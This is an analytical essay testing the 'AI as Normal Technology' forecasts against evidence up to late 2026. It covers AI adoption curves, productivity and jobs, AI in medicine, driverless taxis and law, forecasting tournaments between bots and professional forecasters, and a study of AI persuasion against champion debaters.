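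Its explanation is that AI is general and somewhat humanlike, so people can fit it into their work without much help. A hospital that wanted an older prediction tool had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its computers and train its staff. But a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing, much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal. Workers can start using AI long before their employers make any decision about it, sometimes against company policy.

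The group also rejects time spent using a technology as a measure of its importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon transformed shopping. In April 2025, several news outlets suggested that officials had used a chatbot to work out American tariff rates. If so, a single session affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the share of work hours spent using AI. The group also expected time spent using AI to rise quickly.

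The general forecast has held up, since every measure in the table has risen. Whether hours have risen "quickly" is debatable, because they grew by about half in a little under two years from a very low base. The Amazon example is a good objection to relying on hours alone, but anyone who discards hours needs another sign that AI is changing the economy. Higher output, higher profits or fewer jobs would be such signs, and those measures have moved less than adoption has. The group would add that the adopters who matter most in its scenario are governments, armies and AI companies, which a survey of ordinary workers would largely miss.

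### How long an S-curve takes

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first, fastest when about half of people have adopted, and slow again when only the reluctant are left. The simplest formula for such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where p is the share of users at time t, m is the time when the share reaches one half, and k is the growth rate. The ratio of users to non-users, p / (1 − p), then grows exponentially at rate k. At 10 percent adoption the ratio is 1/9, and at 90 percent it is 9, so it has to grow 81-fold. That takes

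ln 81 / k ≈ 4.4 / k years.

The Census readings, 17.3 percent in early November 2025 and 24.6 percent in late September 2026, both come from the newer question. The ratio of users to non-users rose from 0.209 to 0.326 in about 0.88 years. The logistic growth rate k is therefore ln(0.326 / 0.209) / 0.88, or about 0.50 per year. At that rate, AI use would take 4.4 / 0.50, or just under nine years, to go from 10 to 90 percent of American businesses, and would reach 90 percent in about 2033.

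The older Census question gives almost the same speed. Only 3.7 percent of businesses answered yes in September 2023, and about 10 percent did by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The same method also works for the other measures, including the historical figures for PCs and the internet in the paper by Bick and colleagues:

| What is spreading | First reading | Second reading | k per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
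|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in businesses, newer question | 17.3% | 24.6%, 0.88 years later | 0.50 | 9 |
| AI in businesses, older question | 3.7% | 10%, about 2 years later | 0.5 | 8 to 9 |
| Generative AI among adults | 44.6% | 61.8%, 1.75 years later | 0.40 | 11 |
| The internet among Americans | 20% | 60%, 5 years later | 0.36 | 12 |
| PCs among adults | 20% | 70%, 19 years later | 0.12 | 37 |
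| Generative AI in work hours | 4.1% | 6.3%, about 1.75 years later | 0.26 | 17 |

By this measure, AI is spreading about three times as fast as the PC did and about as fast as the internet did in its early years. This is evidence against the suggestion that AI might be spreading more slowly than PCs did, at least in how widely it is used. It fits the broader claim that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, which include the internet. Intensity of use is growing more slowly. If AI's share of work hours stayed on its current curve, it would not pass 50 percent until about 2037.

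These projections are fragile. An error of half a percentage point in each Census reading could move the nine-year estimate to anywhere from about eight to ten years. The formula also assumes that every business will eventually use AI. If at most half ever did, use would rise from a tenth to nine tenths of that maximum in a little over six years.

The internet's history is a reason not to trust the curve too far. In the internet's seventh year, when 60 percent of Americans were online, this method would have predicted 90 percent five years later. Reaching 90 percent actually took about two decades. AI adoption could fall behind the curve in the same way, or outpace it if a much better product appeared, because the formula doesn't account for which products are on sale. The formula also counts a business as a full adopter if anyone there has used AI in the past two weeks, and it doesn't measure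 what the business gains.

### Productivity and jobs

Most businesses still report no gains from AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share had not grown. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

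Workers report larger gains than executives do. Their latest reported time savings equal 2.2 percent of work hours, which implies that AI has raised productivity by about 1.7 percent in total if saved time turns into output at the rate Bick and colleagues assumed in 2025. That is already more than the 1.5 percent that Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projected by 2035. Either the forecast was too cautious, or workers overestimate their savings, or they spend the saved time on something other than extra output. The executives' answers point to the last two explanations. Even if the 1.7 percent estimate is right, AI has raised productivity by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year since 2024, which would be hard to detect in the national statistics.

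AI's effects on employment are visible but narrow. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count misses jobs that companies never advertised, and it may include some cuts they would have made anyway, since AI is a convenient explanation. In June the bank estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

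Young workers seem to be the worst affected. Stanford researchers found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026). *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October Goldman was warning that the effects had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

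But there has been no general wave of layoffs. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists think the wave is merely late. Tabarrok notes that when the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI. The overall job market did weaken in November 2026, when payrolls fell by 6,000, but employers now cite market and economic conditions more often than AI as a reason for job cuts.

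The largest measured effect of AI on jobs so far is an increase. Goldman estimates that construction work connected to data centres has added 319,000 jobs since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction. Investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a rise equal to 2.1 percent of American GDP. These jobs did not depend on AI diffusing first, because companies hire electricians before anyone can use the data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor's causal chain leaves out an economic boom driven by the expectation that AI will be used. However, the boom doesn't contradict their forecast about transformation, since building data centres changes much less of working life than using AI might.

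### What would refute "decades"?

Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted no numerical threshold for uptake, but they have said which kinds of evidence matter. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, which present the pair's joint work, pair each stage with a measure: benchmarks for methods, trials with real users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the deeper changes that follow. The slides contain no figure that would count as too fast.

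The same slides predict that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does now. The internet took a few decades to reach that point, had small effects on productivity and left most jobs in place. Someone who expects AI to repeat this could see nearly every office worker using it all day and still think the view correct. Even if 90 percent of businesses used AI by 2033, that would not refute the view, because the figure measures how widely AI is used.

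A fair test would set a date and measure both how intensively AI is used and what results it produces. One possible test is whether, by the end of 2030, AI assists at least half of American work hours in the survey by Bick and colleagues and has added at least one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth for three years in a row. Neither is close to happening on present trends. The S-curve for work hours gives about 18 percent by the end of 2030, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI's contribution to productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

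If AI assisted half of all work hours and productivity grew faster, the forecast that the main economic effects would take decades would be wrong, because they would have begun within about eight years of ChatGPT's release. If AI assisted half of all hours but productivity barely moved, people would have changed their habits faster than the view predicted, but it would have been right that the benefits come slowly. Faster productivity growth without much more AI use would be the hardest result to interpret. The growth could have another cause, or AI could be doing the work with few people involved, in which case a survey that asks workers how they spend their hours would no longer measure its spread. Economists could test whether AI was the cause by comparing industries, since those that use it most should have gained most.

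## Does AI still spread slowly where mistakes are costly?

Adoption surveys count a worker who uses AI to edit an email the same as one who uses it to decide who gets a loan. Narayanan and Kapoor separately predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly in "high-consequence tasks" like the second. By late 2026, the forecast has held up fairly well in medicine and law. The main exception is driverless taxis, which now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities.

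### Old statistics and a failed hospital alarm

The forecast rests largely on a list of about 50 applications of *predictive optimization*, the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future behaviour or outcomes. Courts use it to predict crime, insurers to predict risk and child welfare agencies to predict maltreatment. Such systems are widespread, but Narayanan and Kapoor report in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most of them use decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. They rarely found more complex methods, and they found no transformers, the design behind today's language models.

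"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety testing is a major reason AI spreads slowly where mistakes are costly. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail. The paper's example is a tool that the hospital-records software company Epic built to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

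One of the tool's inputs during training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old records, patients on antibiotics often had doctors who already suspected sepsis, so this input revealed what the tool was supposed to predict. But a warning is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no prescription yet. Developers can easily overlook this mistake when a model has many inputs.

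Neither example fully supports the forecast. Hospitals were already using Epic's tool when it failed, so the case shows that testing is hard, not that hospitals wait for good tests. The list of 50 shows that institutions will let a formula guide decisions about people's lives, as long as it is an old one. Safety may not be the only reason they keep the old ones. If people's futures are as hard to predict as Narayanan and Kapoor think elections are, a newer model may add so little accuracy that nobody has a reason to switch.

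### Four more bottlenecks

A system can be capable without being reliable. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan gave the example of an AI agent that scores 70 percent on a test. The agent might succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks every time, in which case an employer can assign it only those tasks. Or it might fail at any given task three times in ten, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

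The team therefore measured reliability separately, checking whether an agent performs consistently, keeps working despite small changes in its environment, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that people can undo. Across about 24 months of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. How much that gain matters depends on the starting point, since going from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of failures but going from 50 to 55 percent changes little.

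Unwritten knowledge also slows the spread of AI. People learn much of their work by doing it, and job titles leave out a lot of it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Karen Levy's research on truck drivers, who, besides driving, keep food at the right temperature, inspect and repair their trucks, guard valuable freight, and may spend hours moving around a yard while they wait for a loading bay. Software that can drive on a highway does none of these tasks, and a developer would have to learn them one industry at a time, or perhaps one company at a time.

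Paul David's history of factories shows why reorganization takes so long. A steam-powered factory had one engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source, left everything else as it was, and gained little. Electric power is portable, so a factory can put each machine wherever the work requires it, but owners took decades to learn how to use this. For the same reason, Narayanan expects AI agents to disappoint as "drop-in replacements" for workers.

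Regulation and liability can force firms to be cautious even when they would rather move quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI, and patients can sue doctors for malpractice. But a legislature can remove a legal barrier with one vote, and it can't change a hospital's habits that way.

### Medicine

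Most American doctors use AI, according to an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in AI as Normal Technology. That includes doctors who only use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 percent said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor think doctors should explore this use, because even an unreliable system can catch errors. These figures are two years old, and models have improved greatly since then, so they are weak evidence of how doctors use AI for diagnosis today.

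In radiology, AI can help with consequential work while doctors stay in charge. Northwestern Engineering's *New AI transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025) describes a trial of nearly 24,000 reports across 11 hospitals. Radiologists completed their X-ray reports 15.5 percent more efficiently on average, and some as much as 40 percent, with no loss of accuracy. Narayanan points out that radiology employment has grown, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would be practically extinct within five years.

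Utah went further in January 2026, when it became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The state waived some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic could test the service. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, including drugs for diabetes and blood pressure, answer a few questions and pay $4.

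According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the system sends anything, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone, calling a clinician when its own rules require it. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Each group needs 1,250 requests to complete both stages of review, so at most one group could have done so by the end of September.

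Doctronic reports no adverse events and 97 percent agreement with human doctors. At that rate, its system would disagree with a doctor on about 300 of every 10,000 renewals. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since doctors also disagree with one another, but the percentage doesn't show how many are dangerous. Utah's medical board wants the state to halt the pilot, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) found doctors wary of it.

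Utah chose to weaken regulation, but the staged reviews kept safety testing in place and patients did not rush to use the service. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that removing one barrier may achieve little while others remain.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is a high-consequence task because a mistake can kill. Developers needed two decades to make driverless cars good enough for paying passengers, but the leading company, Waymo, is now expanding quickly. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of driverless coverage within a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city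 add up to at least 3,600 cars (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

The best public data come from California's regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. That is about 357,000 rides a week, or one for every 110 Californians. But ridership fell in July and August, around the time of a freeway suspension that lasted more than two months, and September was only 8 percent above the previous peak in April. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

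Waymo still tests in stages, but the stages are getting shorter. It opened in Dallas in February and let everyone ride in August, after nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list had tried the service, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). San Diego and Tampa took about six weeks instead of six months, going from their first public riders in early September to open access in mid-October. A developer may have to go through a slow cycle of testing and improvement once, but it does not have to start again in each city. This weakens the argument that AI must learn everything separately in each place, though the argument may still hold for hospitals, which have different owners and don't share all their data.

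Waymo's safety record is improving too. It reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 per million in the previous quarter. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, so this rate isn't directly comparable with police statistics on human drivers. Waymo's remote staff still stepped in about four times for every 100 rides. These interventions increase with miles driven, so a larger fleet will need more help unless the rate falls. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of work when they wrote that more human jobs would involve controlling AI.

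Of the five bottlenecks, reorganization has practically disappeared for taxis, because Waymo built a new service instead of having to persuade old taxi firms to change. Safety testing and reliability remained bottlenecks for two decades but have now weakened, as has the regulatory bottleneck. In August, California approved an expansion that took Waymo's reported area from five counties to 18, although the company said it would extend its service gradually. The long development of driverless cars fits the forecast well, though less so over the past year.

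### Law

Legal rules can stop AI from doing even simple work. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of debt collection. More than 70 percent of people sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York provides a form with boxes to tick, but it asks whether the person wants to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. A non-profit called Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form. A federal judge protected Upsolve from New York's ban on practising law without a licence, but an appeals court removed that protection. A chatbot could probably explain the form as well as a volunteer, but an organization that offered one would take the same legal risk.

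The second bottleneck in their paper is the adversarial nature of the legal system. A client wants to win or settle on good terms, and a better brief helps less if the other side's brief improves too. Digital search should have made document review cheaper, but lawyers responded by requesting and producing more documents. Large companies' average costs for major lawsuits rose from $66 million to $115 million between 2000 and 2008. AI could have a similar effect. Legal scholar Yonathan Arbel expects it to increase the volume of litigation two to five times, and human judges would still have to decide the cases.

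This second argument explains why clients might not benefit from AI, but not why lawyers would be slow to adopt it. If anything, it suggests they would adopt it quickly, because a lawyer whose opponent uses AI would be at a disadvantage without it. The forecast of slow diffusion in law therefore depends more on licensing rules, reliability, and people's wish to have human judges and to understand the contracts they sign.

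Legal licensing restrictions remain in most of the United States, but Arizona weakened them by letting people who aren't lawyers own law firms. The number of businesses operating under its new rules grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah ran a similar experiment, but its number fell from 39 to 11 after it tightened eligibility requirements. Not all of these businesses offer AI, so the figures show how strongly the rules affect new kinds of legal service but don't measure how quickly AI is spreading.

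### From risky domains to risky tasks

When critics of the slow-diffusion claim point out that most doctors use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "even in high risk domains most tasks are actually mundane". This changes their claim less than it might seem to, because their forecast already referred to tasks, although their evidence in April 2025 concerned whole domains, such as insurance and criminal justice.

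The distinction makes the forecast more precise, because letting AI transcribe a note is very different from letting it choose a treatment. But it also creates a loophole, because if AI took over some medical task within two years, a defender of the forecast could call that task mundane. Prescription renewals are a good candidate, since they sound like paperwork. But Nonalgorithmic asks what else the old, slower renewal process did, and one possible answer is that it gave doctors a chance to notice that a patient had got worse.

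A definition that people agreed on in advance would close the loophole. One version could have three parts:

1. A task is high-consequence if one plausible error could kill or seriously injure somebody, or cost them their liberty, their home, custody of a child or more than a month's income.
2. People have handed a task over to AI if its decisions take effect before anyone reviews the individual case.
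3. The measure is AI's share of all such decisions in a country, and nobody may remove a task from the list once counting has begun.

| Task | Is it high-consequence? | Has anyone handed it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a doctor's notes | Yes, if a wrong dose could enter the record | Only where doctors don't check the notes |
| Second opinion on a diagnosis | Yes | No, the doctor decides |
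| Renewing a prescription | Yes, for drugs such as those for diabetes | Yes in Utah, but for very few patients |
| Driving a taxi | Yes | Yes, with occasional remote help |
| Explaining a debt lawsuit | Yes, if the debt is large enough | No, the defendant decides what to file |

The first row shows why it helps to define the consequences and the handover separately. Transcription is safe mainly because doctors can check it. If they stopped checking, this supposedly mundane use would count against the forecast.

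The definition also needs a speed at which diffusion no longer counts as slow. The internet's is a reasonable standard because Narayanan and Kapoor use the internet as an example of slow diffusion. On an S-curve as steep as the internet's in its early years, AI's share of a task would rise from 1 percent to 5 or 6 percent after five years and about 25 percent after ten. If several tasks on the list matched that pace, it would be hard to call diffusion in high-consequence tasks slow.

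Narayanan proposed another test in his keynote. For the time being, he said, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work in high-stakes situations, or run automatically. Waymo's cars have the last two, but they are built for one purpose. A single general-purpose agent that reliably made high-stakes decisions by itself would refute the claim. This makes the claim easy to test, except when a company wraps a general model in a product that does one job. People would then have to agree whether that product is general-purpose.

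### Could AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

If AI became capable enough, it might do the work that now slows its adoption. It could test other systems, manage a hospital's reorganization, or run new firms that have no old habits to change. The AI Futures Project makes this objection more generally, arguing that claims about what AI can't do would be irrelevant if AI could improve itself.

The blogger theahura offers a proof by induction that AI would do every job. If AI can do everything better than humans, and gets any job it can do better, then it does all existing jobs and any new ones this creates. For skills that people haven't written down, theahura suggests simply paying enough workers to record themselves and training the next model on the recordings.

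theahura says people who reject the conclusion have to find something AI can't do. But the bottlenecks mostly challenge the second premise, that the better performer gets the job. A chatbot may already be better than nothing at explaining New York's debt form, but the law still discourages organizations from offering one.

Narayanan's own reply depends on both physical limits and human choices. A clinical trial needs patients and time, and no amount of intelligence in a laboratory can replace them. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling 2026), he accepts that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the "interstitial tasks", such as working out what to do next, because they won't want to leave "unknown unknowns" to AI. In the keynote he said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be "already dystopian", whether or not the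 AI was aligned. He added that preventing it would take hard political work.

The reply about clinical trials is good, although better simulations might make some trials shorter. The reply about companies is a reason to forbid them from handing control to AI, but it doesn't show that anyone will forbid it. Curl and colleagues are more careful, writing that their belief in keeping people involved in the legal system "is a normative position and not an empirical claim". The objection is strongest for unwritten knowledge, which developers can pay to record, and for reorganization, which a new firm can avoid. Waymo has already done so with human founders and managers.

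### Barriers that the authors want to remove

Narayanan and Kapoor no longer treat all of these barriers as fixed. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues criticized resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice, and called identifying a bottleneck only the "starting point" of analysis. For drug trials, the next step would be to ask what hinders testing drugs by computer simulation and how regulators could change. Narayanan had already said in July that rules keeping AI out of productive uses often exist for good reasons but would need to change.

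It is consistent to predict that a barrier will last while campaigning against it. But the forecast of slow diffusion becomes less informative if slow adoption can be attributed to the barriers and fast adoption to successful reform. To avoid this, "AI as Normal Technology" would need two forecasts for each task, one for places that keep the barrier and one for places that remove it.

American states already differ enough to test whether ownership rules are an important bottleneck in law. If they are, AI legal services should spread noticeably faster in Arizona than in states that kept the old rules. If the services spread equally slowly, something else is holding them back, perhaps reliability or clients' habits, and reforming the rules will achieve less than Kapoor and colleagues hope. If the services spread equally fast, the rules were never much of a barrier. Utah's prescription pilot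 suggests that removing one barrier may change little at first. Waymo grew after several barriers had weakened together, so forecasters in medicine and law should also state how many barriers they expect to fall at once.

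## Can AI beat trained people at forecasting and persuasion?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They made the first prediction "particularly" about teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". Neither prediction depends on how quickly hospitals or law firms change. Researchers can test the first by asking AI and people the same questions about the future, and the second by having both try to persuade similar people.

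"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. As of December 2026, that prediction still held, but narrowly. AI had become more persuasive than champion debaters, but the experiments had not shown that it could persuade people to seriously harm their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their wording is somewhat imprecise. They were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as persuaders running out of patience or forecasters often being poorly calibrated, meaning that the events they call 70 percent likely don't happen 70 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor also never said how large a lead would be "meaningful".

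### Irreducible error

Both predictions assume that trained people are already close to the irreducible error, the part that comes from chance. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the average of (f − o)² across questions, where f is the probability a forecaster gives to an event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

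Suppose that in each of 100 elections the incumbent has a 70 percent chance of winning, given everything that anyone could know beforehand. The best possible forecaster says 70 percent every time and can expect to score

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

No forecaster can average an error below 0.21, so that is the irreducible error. A team that says 60 percent every time can expect an error of 0.22. If real teams are like this one, even a perfect AI could improve on them by only 0.01.

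But the limit depends on what forecasters can know. Suppose a new kind of poll shows that half of these incumbents have a 90 percent chance and the other half a 50 percent chance. Someone who uses the poll can expect to score (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, well below the old limit. The same information could already be in thousands of local news reports that no human team has time to read, and AI might gain an advantage by reading them. Nobody observes the true chances in real elections, so a team that scores 0.22 can't tell whether the limit is 0.21 or 0.10.

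### Professional forecasters against bots

The closest test of the forecast is a series of tournaments in which the forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On yes-or-no questions, each team combines its members' forecasts with a very simple automated tool, the median.

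In the table below, a score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The scale is logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 82 percent as high as the professionals did. The latest results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

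| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Were the professionals ahead by more than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their forecast in April 2025, the bots were well behind and not visibly catching up, but a year later they had almost closed the gap.

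The teams may not be equally good even now. On the 99 questions both teams answered in spring 2026, the 95 percent confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. For the summer round, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Four individual professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

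Many of the questions also have little to do with geopolitics. One spring question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots were ahead on numeric questions like that one and behind on yes-or-no questions, although the samples were small. An AI lead that came mostly from questions about sales figures would not refute a prediction about elections and wars.

### A baseline from 2024

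Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are more favorable to AI. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that AI would close it in November 2026.

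AI reached this level earlier than expected. In July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, even ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often require judgement about a novel event, whereas the benchmark's other questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts.

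But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the newest systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it reported that superforecasters also complained that with several systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human mark by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Until that round has results, Metaculus offers better evidence because its people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time.

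*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found another weakness in ForecastBench, which gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, so a system can do well by copying that price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than chance would explain. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. These results would be expected if the price's error were already near the irreducible minimum, or if the market's traders already included the best people and the best bots.

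Some bots seem to beat markets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The profit shows that the AI did better than the people it bet against, who were not necessarily trained forecasters or working in teams. Luck may also have played a part, since people who lose money with AI are less likely to talk about it at conferences.

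Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He retracted that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, including first.

### Evolution or tools?

Scott Alexander had rejected the forecast in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay. He accepted that some error is irreducible but saw no reason why the limit should lie at the human level, since human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where making the most accurate possible forecasts brought no advantage. He also argued that people would have taken professional pundits for the limit in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without special software in 2020, and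 that each time somebody did better soon afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that Alexander had missed their point, because they attribute human ability to tools rather than biology. They say that polls, statistics and training have improved forecasting, and that AI will be another such tool. They add that better data can lower the irreducible error. But they deny that forecasting resembles chess, where an enormous amount of fast calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can get almost everything out of the available data.

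Both sides agree that forecasting has improved and will improve further, but they disagree about whether the next improvement will come from people or AI. The reply about tools makes this disagreement hard to test, because a human team that may use the same AI as its opponent can tie by copying the AI's forecasts. It would lose only if it made those forecasts worse, so the prediction that AI won't beat such a team is almost impossible to refute and tells us very little about AI.

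The original wording avoids this problem, because "simple automated tools" can't reasonably include the world's most advanced AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor also refer to simple tools again at the end of their reply. The forecast is therefore testable if tournament organizers stop the human team from consulting advanced AI, or at least record when it does. A better tournament would have three entrants: AI alone, a trained team with simple tools, and a trained team with the same AI. If AI alone clearly beat the team with simple tools, the forecast would be false. If it also did as well as the team that used AI, the people would add nothing, as in chess. That would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic claim that AI is not usefully more intelligent than people who work with it.

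In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026), Alexander returned to the question of how large a clear lead would be. He was answering Daniel Reeves, whose 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on American football and 6 percent on film revenues. Those results suggest that little skill is left to gain. Alexander replied that sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable, for instance by capping teams' salaries. On Metaculus, the professionals' Brier score is 0.13 better than answering 50 percent every time, whereas in the sports data the difference was only 0.04.

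Alexander thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. He roughly estimates that if a market of skilled forecasters gave a 50 percent chance to an event that then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54, 56 or 62 percent, depending on which earlier advance he uses as a guide.

Even the lowest of these would be worth about 8 points on Metaculus's scale. It would be reasonable to say the forecast has failed if the bot team beats the professionals by at least 8 points on geopolitical questions in two tournaments in a row. That has not happened, but the bots gained more than 16 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

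### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

AI has advanced further in persuasion than in forecasting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

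The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but AI still moved people 4.1 points more than they did.

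The AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held its messages to roughly human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, this number predicted success very well. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

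At equal speed, the best people were as persuasive as the AI, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that human skill is near a limit. But the result counts against their claim that people's slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, because slowness kept the debaters from winning in text conversations. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use AI themselves to catch up.

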